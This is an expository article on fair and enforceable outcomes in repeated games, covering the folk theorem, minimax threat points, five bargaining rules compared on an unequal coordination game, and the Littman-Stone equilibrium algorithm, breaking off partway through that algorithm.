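# Computing fair and enforceable outcomes for repeated games

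## Repeated games, threats and the folk theorem

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game round after round, and each can respond to what happened in earlier rounds. Two shops that set their prices every week are playing one, as are two farmers who draw on the same well. Repetition can lead self-interested players to cooperate, because someone who would cheat a stranger may deal honestly with a partner who can retaliate next week. It also makes many other arrangements stable, including some that are unequal or leave the players badly off. Anyone who builds a computer agent for a repeated game therefore has to decide which arrangement the agent should aim for and how it should respond when the other player deviates.

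The game played in each round is called the stage game. Each player picks an action without seeing the others' choices. Together, these actions form a joint action, which determines each player's payoff. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs below come from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a survey that accompanied that year's economics prize. Row's payoff is listed first.

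| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Row earns 3 instead of 2 by defecting if Column cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Column defects. Column faces the same choice, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would get 2 if they cooperated. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own, and mutual defection is the only one in this stage game.

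In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of play. Being able to respond to past play does not help the players here if both know in advance which round is the last. Vincent Conitzer explains why in his lecture slides *Repeated games* by reasoning backwards from the last round. Both players defect in that round because no rounds follow it. They also defect in the round before, because nothing they do there can change the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Most of the theory therefore assumes play with no known end.

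In an infinitely repeated game, the total payoff is infinite for almost any strategy, so theorists use either a long-run average or a discounted sum. The long-run average is the limit of the mean payoff over the first *n* rounds as *n* grows. Conitzer points out that this average may not converge, for instance if play alternates between ever longer stretches of high and low payoffs. The discounted sum multiplies the payoff *t* rounds ahead by δ^t, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. A textbook chapter, *Repeated Games*, also interprets δ as the probability that another round takes place, in which case the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, or ten rounds for δ = 0.9. Multiplying the discounted sum by 1 − δ returns it to the scale of a single round, so a constant payoff of 2 per round gives a value of 2.

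A million bad rounds at the start don't change the long-run average payoff. This measure keeps proofs short, but it assumes players are more patient than anyone is. The discounted sum, which gives earlier rounds more weight, is more realistic but messier to work with.

### How a threat supports cooperation

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate until someone defects, and from then on defect forever. While both cooperate, each gets 2 a round. A player who defects gets 3 once and at most 1 in every later round. The single gain doesn't affect the long-run average, so the defector averages at most 1 instead of 2. With discounting, the defector's payoff on the scale of one round is at most (1 − δ)·3 + δ·1, or 3 − 2δ, which is no better than 2 when δ is at least 1/2. An impatient player with δ = 0.25 could get 2.5 by defecting and should do so, while a player with δ = 0.75 would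 get at most 1.5 and should keep cooperating.

The patience required for a threat to work depends on the payoffs. Robert Aumann (2005) gave an example with a much larger temptation in his prize lecture, *War and Peace*. Each round, Rowena divides either evenly, so that she and Colin get 10 each, or greedily, so that she gets 100 and he gets 1. Colin simultaneously chooses whether to acquiesce or punish, and punishing leaves both with nothing. In a single round, Rowena is greedy and Colin acquiesces. Over many rounds, Colin can threaten to punish forever after the first greedy division. Rowena then compares 10 in every round with 100 once and nothing afterwards. Dividing evenly is at least as good for her only if 10/(1 − δ) is at least 100, that is, if δ is at least 0.9. If δ is lower, no threat by Colin works, because zero forever is the worst he can inflict.

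### Feasible and enforceable payoffs

Steady cooperation is one of many stable arrangements. Finding the others requires knowing which payoffs the players can reach, and which of those every player would accept rather than fight.

Feasible payoffs are the average payoffs that players can reach by mixing or rotating joint actions. With Row's payoff on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical, the four outcomes of the Prisoner's Dilemma are the points (1, 1), (3, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 3). Rotating among joint actions yields weighted averages of these points. For example, players who alternate between (2, 2) and (0, 3) average (1, 2.5). All the weighted averages together fill a rhombus with the four outcomes at its corners. Conitzer asks his students about two further pairs, (0.5, 2.75) and (3, 0.1). The first is feasible because players can reach it with one round of mutual cooperation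 for every three rounds in which only Column defects. The second lies outside the rhombus because Row can average 3 only if Row alone defects practically all the time, and then Column averages 0.

What a player will put up with depends on what the others can do to that player. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player who responds as well as possible. For player 1 in a two-player game, with *u*₁ for the payoff and *s*₁ and *s*₂ for the two players' stage-game strategies, it is

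*v*₁ = min over *s*₂ of ( max over *s*₁ of *u*₁(*s*₁, *s*₂) ).

Player 1's minimax value is the payoff from player 1's best reply when player 2 chooses the strategy that makes this payoff as small as possible. The list of all players' minimax values is the threat point, or disagreement point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Row's best reply earns 3 if Column cooperates and 1 if Column defects, so Column punishes Row by defecting, and Row's minimax value is 1. The game is symmetric, so the threat point is (1, 1).

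The threat point coincides with the stage game's equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two can differ in other games. In Aumann's game, Colin can hold Rowena to 0 by punishing, and Rowena can hold Colin to 1 by being greedy, so the threat point is (0, 1), while the one-shot equilibrium payoffs are (100, 1). The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of firms that choose how much to produce. They can punish a rival by flooding the market until profits fall to zero, well below what each would earn in the one-shot equilibrium. Some textbooks, including *Repeated Games*, still use the equilibrium payoffs as the lower bound because this makes the proofs easier, although it gives a smaller region of payoffs.

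The strategies in the formula may be mixed, with players choosing actions at random with set probabilities. This can lower the minimax value a good deal. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If player 2 had to commit to one side, player 1 would match it and win 1 every time. Player 2 can instead hold player 1 to an average of 0 by tossing the coin.

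In matching pennies, player 1 can also guarantee an expected payoff of 0 without knowing what player 2 will do, by tossing a coin. The threat point and the guaranteed payoff are equal in all finite two-player games with mixed strategies. If player 2 aims only to hurt player 1, player 2's own payoffs don't matter, and the game can be treated as zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it makes no difference who commits first in a finite zero-sum game with mixed strategies, so the lowest payoff player 2 can hold player 1 to is also the highest player 1 can guarantee. With three or more players the two can differ, as Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin (1986) observed in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, because punishers who secretly coordinate their random choices may be able to push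 their victim's payoff lower than punishers who randomize independently.

Payoffs are enforceable if they give every player at least their minimax value. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this requirement cuts off both sharp ends of the rhombus, leaving a four-sided region half the original area, with corners at (1, 1), (1, 2.5), (2, 2) and (2.5, 1). The pair (0.5, 2.75) is excluded because Row would do better by always defecting. A player's advantage is their payoff minus their minimax value, so (2, 2) gives each player an advantage of 1, while (1, 2.5) gives Row 0 and Column 1.5.

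### The folk theorem

The folk theorem states that, when players care about long-run averages, a list of payoffs is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game exactly when it is feasible and enforceable. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, call it obvious that an equilibrium must meet these two conditions, but surprising that nothing else is necessary.

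*Proof of the Folk Theorem*, a lecture note based on the textbook treatment by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, proves in a few lines that every equilibrium payoff is feasible and gives each player at least the minimax value. Suppose an equilibrium gave some player less than that. After any history, the player could play a best reply to what the others' strategies prescribe for the coming round, which by definition earns at least the minimax value. Doing this in every round would average at least the minimax value, so the player would gain by deviating, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. The payoffs are feasible because any average of stage payoffs is feasible by definition.

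For the other direction, take any feasible and enforceable payoffs as the target and write them as a weighted average of the payoffs from joint actions, where the weights are fractions with a common denominator γ. The players repeat a schedule of γ rounds in which each joint action with weight β/γ appears β times, so their average payoffs equal the target. If one player deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax value forever. The deviator may gain in one round, but that gain doesn't change the long-run average, and afterwards the deviator averages no more than the minimax value. The target gave at least as much, so no player has a reason to deviate.

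As an example, suppose Row and Column repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate for two rounds and Column alone defects in the third. Row's payoffs are 2, 2, 0 and Column's are 2, 2, 3, so the averages are 4/3 and 7/3. Row does worse than Column, but still better than the long-run average of at most 1 that Row would get by deviating. The order of the rounds doesn't affect the averages, but it matters once Row discounts the future. Row is most tempted to defect in the second round of the cycle, when a payoff of 0 comes next. The threat of permanent defection then deters Row only if δ is about 0.83 or more, compared with 1/2 for steady cooperation.

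Some versions of the theorem let players act on a public coin toss instead of a schedule. Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) proved in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* that patient players can attain the same payoffs without the coin toss.

### Threats that players would carry out

The proof above has a weakness, which Aumann's game illustrates. Colin's threat to punish forever deters Rowena from dividing greedily, and since she never tests it, the pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium. But if she did take the 100, Colin would have to give up the 1 he could get by acquiescing in every later round, and he would gain nothing in return. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats because the strategies must remain an equilibrium after every history, including histories that the players never expect to see. In the fix Aumann sketches, Colin punishes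 only until Rowena's greed is no longer profitable, and if he fails to punish, Rowena punishes him by dividing greedily. Any player who skips a prescribed punishment is punished next. The Prisoner's Dilemma does not have this problem, because permanent mutual defection repeats an equilibrium of the stage game and neither player can gain by leaving it.

The folk theorem got its name because game theorists conjectured in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, that enough repetition would let rational players cooperate. The Academy credits Aumann with the first precise and general statement, in 1959. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, James Friedman (1971) showed that players who discount can, if they are patient enough, sustain any feasible outcome that gives all of them more than a stage-game equilibrium does, by threatening to fall back on that equilibrium. In 1976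 Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and independently Rubinstein, proved that without discounting, every feasible and enforceable outcome can be sustained in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Neither proof was published for years; Aumann and Shapley's appeared in *Long-term competition* (Aumann and Shapley, 1994). In 1986 Fudenberg and Maskin extended the result to patient players who discount, for any two-player target that gives both players more than their minimax values. The punishments they use last a fixed number of rounds and restart if anyone deviates from them.

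### From a region to a target

This leaves a player with too many equilibria. Benoît and Krishna (1996), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, describe the set of equilibrium outcomes as "essentially unrestricted" when the future matters enough. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, patient players can sustain steady cooperation at (2, 2), permanent defection at (1, 1), or a deal at (1.1, 2.4) in which Column takes nearly all the gains. Requiring efficiency rules out every outcome that some other outcome beats for both players. This removes the interior of the region but keeps its whole upper edge, which runs from (1, 2.5) through (2, 2) to (2.5, 1). Along that edge, any move that helps one player hurts the other.

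Finding some equilibrium is easy. Conitzer gives a method for two-player games that runs in time polynomial in the size of the game. It computes both players' minimax values and picks any feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least that much. The players rotate through the joint actions that produce this pair, and any deviation is punished forever. If both players use the strategies that guarantee their minimax values, the resulting payoff pair always qualifies. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this pair comes from mutual defection and is the worst point in the region for both players.

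An agent that wants more than this has to compute a better target, have a reason for choosing it that the other player might share, and back it with a punishment. Finding such a reason is the difficult part, and several fairness rules could provide one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the reason hardly matters, because the players' positions are interchangeable and (2, 2) is the obvious target, but there may be no obvious target when the players have unequal payoffs.

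## One unequal game under five fairness rules

In the game below, Row and Column each choose A or B, and both get nothing unless their choices match. Row prefers to match on A, and Column prefers to match on B.

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Two firms face a choice like this when they need a common technical standard and each has developed its own. Game theorists usually call this game Battle of the Sexes. The stakes are unequal in this version because Row gains 6 more from matching on A than on B, while Column gains only 2 more from matching on B than on A.

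Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players can't gain by cheating in this game. If both are due to choose A, the one who switches to B gets 0 in that round. Any schedule of A rounds and B rounds is therefore an equilibrium, even without a punishment phase. The players can still disagree about the mix, and a player who finds the proposed mix unfair can refuse it. Most fairness rules therefore start from what each player would get without an agreement.

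The threat point is one measure of that. Suppose Column chooses A with probability *q*. Row then earns 8*q* on average from A and 2(1 − *q*) from B, and takes whichever is larger. Column minimizes the larger one by making the two equal at *q* = 0.2, which leaves Row with 1.6. Similarly, Row can hold Column to an average of 4/3 from either action by choosing A with probability 2/3. These two values give the threat point, (1.6, 1.33).

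The efficient targets all come from rounds in which the players match. Let *p* be the share of rounds on A. The average payoffs are

(2 + 6*p*, 4 − 2*p*),

and the advantages over the threat point are 0.4 + 6*p* for Row and 2.67 − 2*p* for Column. Both are positive for every *p* from 0 to 1, so all of these targets are enforceable. Raising *p* always gives Row three times as much as it costs Column. Much of the disagreement between the rules comes down to how they treat this rate of exchange.

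### Five targets

The egalitarian solution makes the smallest advantage as large as possible. Row's advantage rises with *p* and Column's falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they are equal:

0.4 + 6*p* = 2.67 − 2*p*.

This gives *p* = 0.283, payoffs of (3.70, 3.43) and an advantage of 2.1 for each player.

Equal turns is a simpler rule. The players spend half the rounds on Row's favourite outcome and half on Column's, so *p* = 0.5 and the payoffs are (5, 3).

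The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution compares each player's advantage with the largest advantage that player could have at any enforceable target. Row's best payoff is 8, for an advantage of 6.4, and Column's is 4, for an advantage of 2.67. The rule gives both players the same fraction of their best advantage, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

(0.4 + 6*p*)/6.4 = (2.67 − 2*p*)/2.67.

The solution is *p* = 0.556, with payoffs of (5.33, 2.89). Each player gets 7/12 of the best advantage.

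The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the advantages, (0.4 + 6*p*)(2.67 − 2*p*). Its derivative is 15.2 − 24*p*, which is zero at *p* = 0.633. The payoffs are (5.80, 2.73) and the advantages are 4.2 and 1.4. Their ratio is again the rate of exchange, three to one, because at the maximum a small change in *p* raises one advantage by the same percentage as it lowers the other.

The largest-sum rule, which economists call utilitarian, maximises the total payoff. The total is 6 + 4*p*, so the players choose A in every round and get (8, 2).

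| Rule | *p* | Payoffs | Advantages | Shortest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.283 | 3.70, 3.43 | 2.10, 2.10 | A in 17 of 60 rounds |
| Equal turns | 0.500 | 5.00, 3.00 | 3.40, 1.67 | A in 1 of 2 rounds |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.556 | 5.33, 2.89 | 3.73, 1.56 | A in 5 of 9 rounds |
| Nash bargaining | 0.633 | 5.80, 2.73 | 4.20, 1.40 | A in 19 of 30 rounds |
| Largest sum | 1.000 | 8.00, 2.00 | 6.40, 0.67 | A in every round |

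Row gets more than twice as much at the bottom of this table as at the top.

### The axioms behind the rules

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, aimed to predict how much two highly rational people should each expect from a bargain if they have equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's tastes. Later researchers also read rules like Nash's as advice that an arbitrator might give, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Under either interpretation, researchers write down properties, or axioms, that a good rule should have and look for the rules that have them.

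Nash proved that maximising the product of the advantages is the only rule that satisfies four axioms. The target must be efficient. Players in interchangeable positions must get equal payoffs (symmetry). Changing the units or the zero point of one player's payoffs must not change what the players do (scale invariance). If some options disappear but the old target is still available, it must remain the target (contraction independence).

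The A/B game shows how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us measure Row's advantage in units of 4.2 and Column's in units of 1.4, so that the Nash target becomes (1, 1). In these units, the two advantages add up to 2 at every efficient target. A larger, symmetric problem would let the players reach every pair of advantages with a sum of 2 or less, within some wide limits. Symmetry and efficiency require its target to be (1, 1). The real game offers only some of those pairs, but it does offer (1, 1), so contraction independence makes that the target here too. Converting back to the original units gives *p* = 0.633.

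Contraction independence is the most disputed axiom. Suppose an outside restriction limits A to 70% of rounds, which lowers Row's best payoff from 8 to 6.2. The Nash target stays at 63.3% of rounds on A, which is still allowed. The Kalai-Smorodinsky target falls from 55.6% to 44.4%, because the rule measures Row's gain against Row's best possible gain, which has shrunk. The dispute is over whether a payoff that Row was never going to get should strengthen Row's claim. One could argue that it should, because it shows how much Row is giving up, or that it should not, because Row could only wish for it.

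*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) keeps Nash's first three axioms and replaces the fourth with individual monotonicity. Under this axiom, a player must not lose when the players gain new options and the other player's best payoff stays the same. The Nash rule can violate it. If Column's payoff from matching on A rises from 2 to 2.7 and the threat point stays fixed, as the axiom requires, every schedule that includes A becomes better for Column. But Column also gives up less by conceding A rounds, so the Nash rule raises *p* to 0.992, and Column's payoff falls from 2.73 to 2.71. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, Column's payoff rises from 2.89 to 3.14.

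A loss of 0.02 is tiny, but its direction is awkward for a rule that is supposed to be fair. The better case for the Nash rule is probably the one Nash had in mind, that it describes where hard bargaining ends. In a well-known result reviewed by Kıbrıs, two players take turns making offers until one accepts, and the outcome approaches the Nash solution as the players become more patient. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule is attractive for a different reason: both players make the same relative sacrifice. In the A/B game, each gives up 5/12 of their best possible advantage. The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea, and for two players his rule is the same as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*.

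The egalitarian rule is the only one that satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, under which new options never hurt anyone, together with symmetry, weak efficiency, and independence from the zero points of the payoffs. Kıbrıs derives this result from Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates the stronger monotonicity axiom. If the authorities lift the 70% cap, Row's best payoff goes back up to 8, and Column's payoff drops from 3.11 to 2.89 although no option has disappeared. The egalitarian target is 0.283 with or without the cap.

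This makes the egalitarian rule hard to manipulate through the agenda. Suppose the players first reach an agreement under the cap, then negotiate again from that agreement after the cap is removed. Under the egalitarian rule, they end where they would have ended in one step. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the first agreement gives Row 4.67. It is already efficient, so the second round cannot improve it for both players, and Row stays at 4.67 instead of getting 5.33. Kalai used such a condition, step-by-step negotiation, to single out the proportional rules, which fix the ratio of the players' advantages in advance. The egalitarian rule is the proportional rule with a ratio of one to one.

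Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2020), in *A Novel Individually Rational Objective In Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, chose the egalitarian solution as the goal for learning agents in repeated games. They cited its monotonicity and its link to John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to whoever is worst off. In their example game, the joint action with the largest total payoff gives the first player only 0.1, which that player would reject because it can secure 0.3 alone. The egalitarian solution gives both players about 0.9.

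The largest-sum rule makes more sense when the players can pay each other. If payoffs in the A/B game were dollars, Row and Column could choose A every round for a total of 10, and Row could give Column 2.87 of it. Each would then be 3.53 above the threat point. The egalitarian, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash rules would all select this deal, and Nash observed in 1950 that a common medium of exchange leads to equal money profits. Without side payments, the largest-sum rule gives Column only 2 per round and no compensation for helping Row get 8. The rule still has some support among theorists. *Step-by-step negotiations and utilitarianism* derives a version that respects the threat point from a list of axioms. Weakening one of them, an efficiency condition, admits only one more rule, the egalitarian one.

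No comparable theorem supports equal turns, and in some games it is a poor rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, alternating between the players' favourite outcomes gives each player 1.5, although steady cooperation would give each 2. But in the A/B game, equal turns gives payoffs close to a benchmark from bargaining theory, which is what each player would expect if a coin toss decided who dictates the outcome and the loser got only their threat-point payoff. Row would expect (8 + 1.6)/2 = 4.8 and Column (4 + 1.33)/2 = 2.67. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) discusses an axiom that requires every player to get at least this much. Only values of *p* between 0.467 and 0.667 satisfy this axiom. Equal turns, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Nash all fall in that range, while the egalitarian target gives Row too little and the largest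 sum gives Column too little.

### Changing the units

Multiplying all of Column's payoffs by three means that matching on A gives (8, 6) and matching on B gives (2, 12). If the numbers only represent Column's preferences, the game hasn't changed, because Column would accept and reject the same gambles as before.

Tripling Column's payoffs changes the threat point to (1.6, 4) and Column's advantage to 8 − 6*p*. The egalitarian condition is now 0.4 + 6*p* = 8 − 6*p*, which gives *p* = 0.633 instead of 0.283. The rule gives Row more rounds because Column's advantage is now numerically larger, and Column's payoff in the old units falls from 3.43 to 2.73. The Nash product is three times as large at every *p*, so its maximum stays at 0.633. Kalai-Smorodinsky stays at 0.556 because it compares fractions, and equal turns stays at 0.5 because it doesn't use the payoffs. The largest-sum rule no longer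 gives an answer, since the total is 14 at every *p*. With a factor of four, it would recommend matching on B in every round.

The egalitarian target moved exactly onto the Nash target because tripling cancels the three-to-one rate of exchange between the players. Rachmilevitch credits John Harsanyi with the general result, from 1959, that payoffs can always be rescaled so that the egalitarian, largest-sum and Nash targets coincide. Rachmilevitch also reports that, for two players, the Nash rule is the only one that does not depend on the units of payoff, responds smoothly to small changes in the game, and never gives either player less than the smaller of the amounts they would get under the egalitarian and largest-sum rules.

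The choice of unit can decide everything under the egalitarian rule. If a factor *k* multiplies Column's payoffs, the target is

*p* = (2.67*k* − 0.4)/(6 + 2*k*).

This is 0 at *k* = 0.15 and reaches 1 at *k* = 9.6. Whoever sets *k* between those values can make any efficient target the egalitarian one. Column would want to report small numbers.

Because the Nash rule is scale invariant, its outcome does not depend on the unit or zero point of a player's payoffs, but it does depend on the player's attitude to risk. In an example by Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − *t* and the candidate's is *t*, so the Nash rule gives a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is more averse to risk, with a payoff of √*t*, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff to 0.38. A negotiator who can hide some of that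 aversion therefore gets a better outcome.

### Comparing a person with a machine

The egalitarian and largest-sum rules only make sense if one unit of Row's payoff is comparable with one unit of Column's. The payoffs in Nash's paper are not comparable in this way, because they follow John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived numerical utilities from a person's choices between gambles. One can infer from Row's choices that the step from 2 to 8 matters three times as much to Row as the step from 0 to 2, but not how either step compares with a gain to Column. Rachmilevitch describes a second tradition in which payoffs do have a common unit, such as willingness to pay for a share of some resource. In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Lloyd Shapley (1967) distinguished two purposes for such comparisons, efficiency and equity.

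Some have tried to derive a common unit from the game itself. In *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, the philosopher Richard Braithwaite (1955) wanted to arbitrate between two neighbours, a classical pianist and a jazz trumpeter, who disturb each other's playing. As Suppes (1958) explains in his review, each player has a safest strategy, which guarantees the minimax value, and a most harmful one, which keeps the other player's payoff down. Braithwaite assumed that both players gain equally by switching from their safest strategy to their most harmful one while the other plays safe.

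In the A/B game, this switch gains Row 2.18 and Column 1.31, so one unit for Column would count as 5/3 of a unit for Row. Braithwaite combined this with an arbitration scheme by Howard Raiffa, in which the players' threats first determine their relative positions and the players then improve on the result together. With Braithwaite's unit, the scheme gives *p* = 0.5, or equal turns, but this result still depends on the assumption about equal benefits. Suppes reasonably doubted that real parties to a dispute would care about Braithwaite's geometrical arguments for that assumption.

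The difficulty is worse if Column is a computer program. Its designers chose its payoff numbers, and a program that maximises its average payoff would play the same way against a given opponent if they tripled every number. There is no further fact about how much the extra points are worth to the program, or at least none that its play could reveal. If the program earns money for an owner, one can compare the owner's money with Row's, which again means comparing two people. If nobody receives the program's points, equal advantages for Row and Column are only equal numbers.

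That may be enough for choosing a target. Two players who see the same payoff table can agree to count each other's points equally, as card players do, without believing that points measure welfare. Designers often build in such a convention. The model by Tossou and colleagues, for instance, puts both players' rewards between 0 and 1. But different conventions give different results. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule sets each player's minimax value to 0 and best enforceable payoff to 1, then equalises the gains, which makes *p* 0.556. Equalising the raw points gives 0.283. For a machine that plays with a person, the egalitarian rule is easiest to defend when both earn visible points on one scale. Without such a scale, a rule that ignores units seems safer.

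### Choosing the disagreement point

All the calculations so far, except for equal turns and the largest sum, assumed that the players fall back on their minimax values if they cannot agree. Munoz de Cote and Littman make the same assumption in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, because they argue that no rational player would accept less than a guaranteed payoff. The assumption is also practical because each player has only one minimax value.

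The one-shot equilibrium is a less convenient fallback because a game can have several. The A/B game has three: both players choose A, both choose B, or both randomise, with Row choosing A two thirds of the time and Column one fifth. The randomised equilibrium gives payoffs of (1.6, 1.33), the same as the threat point. If the fallback is (8, 2), the only target that is no worse for Row is (8, 2) itself, and the same is true for Column with (2, 4). Choosing either of these as the fallback therefore decides the outcome in one player's favour.

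In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953), each player first commits to a threat, the action or mix of actions to use if talks fail. The payoffs from the two threats become the disagreement point, and the Nash bargaining solution then determines the deal. Players choose their threats based on the deal they will lead to.

The efficient targets in the A/B game satisfy Row's payoff + 3 × Column's payoff = 14. With a disagreement point of (*d*₁, *d*₂), the Nash rule therefore gives Row

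(14 + *d*₁ − 3*d*₂)/2.

Row wants *d*₁ − 3*d*₂ to be as large as possible, and Column wants it to be as small as possible. It equals 2 if both threaten A, −10 if both threaten B, and 0 if the threats differ. Threatening A is better for Row whatever Column does, and Column's best response is to threaten B. The disagreement point is therefore (0, 0), and the deal is *p* = 0.833 with payoffs of (7, 2.33). Row gets 1.2 more than under the deal based on minimax values.

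The same two threats are optimal under the egalitarian rule, but they move the target in the opposite direction, from 0.283 to 0.25. Moving from the threat point to (0, 0) lowers Row's payoff by 1.6 and Column's by 1.33. The egalitarian rule weights these losses equally, so Row's larger loss weakens its position. The Nash rule weights Column's loss three times as heavily, so it counts as 4 and Row's position improves.

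The three disagreement points all differ if Column gets a third action, C, which pays (0, −1) whatever Row does. Column can now hold Row to 0 by always choosing C, so the minimax values are (0, 1.33). C is always worse for Column than A or B, so no one-shot equilibrium includes it. It also doesn't help as a threat in Nash's sense, because it hurts Column too much.

| Disagreement point in the game with C | Payoffs | Egalitarian *p* | Nash *p* |
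|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax values | 0, 1.33 | 0.083 | 0.500 |
| One-shot equilibrium with randomising | 1.6, 1.33 | 0.283 | 0.633 |
| Optimal threats | 0, 0 | 0.250 | 0.833 |

Unlike minimax values, Nash's threats take account of how much a threat hurts the player who makes it, but they require commitment. If Row keeps choosing A and Column keeps choosing B, both get nothing, and either would do better by giving in. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes a setting where players benefit from such stubbornness. The players can sign a binding contract at any time that fixes all later payoffs. There is also a small chance that either player is a stubborn type who follows a preset strategy. One such type demands the payoff from Nash's threat game and carries out the threat until the other side accepts. Rational players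 gain by imitating stubborn types, so each waits for the other to concede. As the chance of real stubbornness shrinks to zero, the payoffs approach those of Nash's threat game. In the A/B game, Row would hold out for 7 and keep choosing A, and Column would hold out for 2.33 and keep choosing B.

This result depends on the contracts. Abreu and Pearce point out that without them the folk theorem's many equilibria return, even when some players may be stubborn. Agents in most repeated games cannot sign contracts, which is a reason to stay with minimax values even though they don't account for what the punisher loses by punishing. The choice still matters in the game with C. An agent in Column's place that uses minimax values and the Nash rule will aim for equal turns, relying on the threat of a punishment in which it loses 1 every round. If Row doubts that Column would ever carry out that punishment,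 Row has reason to hold out for 0.633.

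## The two-player algorithm of Littman and Stone

An agent that has chosen a fairness rule still has to compute the target, turn it into a schedule and decide how to punish deviations. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2005) shows how to find such an equilibrium in polynomial time for two players who care about long-run averages. This means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the payoff table. The algorithm, first published in 2003, turns the proof of the folk theorem into a program. It is older and more complicated than the recipe in Conitzer's slides, which takes any enforceable payoffs and punishes deviators forever. Conitzer calls the equilibrium that Littman and Stone compute "nicer" and adds that it is subgame perfect.

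Tossou and colleagues give a small game in which the best target is easy to miss.

| | Column chooses C | Column chooses D |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses C | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.8 |
| Row chooses D | 1.8, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets more from D than from C whatever the other does, so the only one-shot equilibrium is mutual D, which gives each player 0.3. Mutual C gives each player 0.8, but a player who chooses D alone gets 1.8, which is high enough that both do better on average by taking turns choosing D alone. Below, CD means that Row chooses C and Column chooses D, and DC means the reverse.

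### Threats from two linear programs

The computation starts with the threat point. A linear program minimises or maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are themselves weighted sums, and standard methods solve it in polynomial time. To find the harshest punishment for Row, let *y*ⱼ be the probability that Column plays action *j*. The program is

minimise *v*, subject to Σⱼ *y*ⱼ *u*₁(*i*, *j*) ≤ *v* for every action *i* of Row,

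where the probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1. Each constraint caps what Row can earn from one action. The lowest possible cap is Row's minimax value, and the probabilities that achieve it form what Munoz de Cote and Littman call Column's attack strategy. Every linear program has a mirror image, its dual, and here the dual yields Row's defensive strategy, which guarantees Row the same value against any opponent. A second program with Column's payoffs gives the other half of the threat point.

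If Column plays C with probability *y* in the game above, Row earns 0.1 + 0.7*y* from C and 0.3 + 1.5*y* from D. The cap on Row's payoff is lowest at *y* = 0, so Column attacks by always playing D, and Row's minimax value is 0.3. Column's minimax value is also 0.3, because Row can attack the same way.

### The search for a target

The next step works with any enforceable target that a computer can find quickly. The egalitarian solution is one, and finding it takes only arithmetic. For each joint action, the table lists the two players' advantages over the threat point and the difference between them.

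| Joint action | Row's advantage | Column's advantage | Gap (Row minus Column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| CD | −0.2 | 1.5 | −1.7 |
| DC | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Tossou and colleagues go through all pairs of joint actions and compute the best mix of each. Take a pair *a* and *a′*, with gaps *g*(*a*) and *g*(*a′*). If one gap is negative and the other positive, the best mix makes the two players' advantages equal, and the share of rounds on *a* is

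*w* = *g*(*a′*) / (*g*(*a′*) − *g*(*a*)).

If neither gap is positive, Row is not ahead at either joint action, and the players should play whichever is better for Row. If neither gap is negative, they should play whichever is better for Column. A pair's score is the smaller of the two advantages under its best mix, and the pair with the highest score gives the target.

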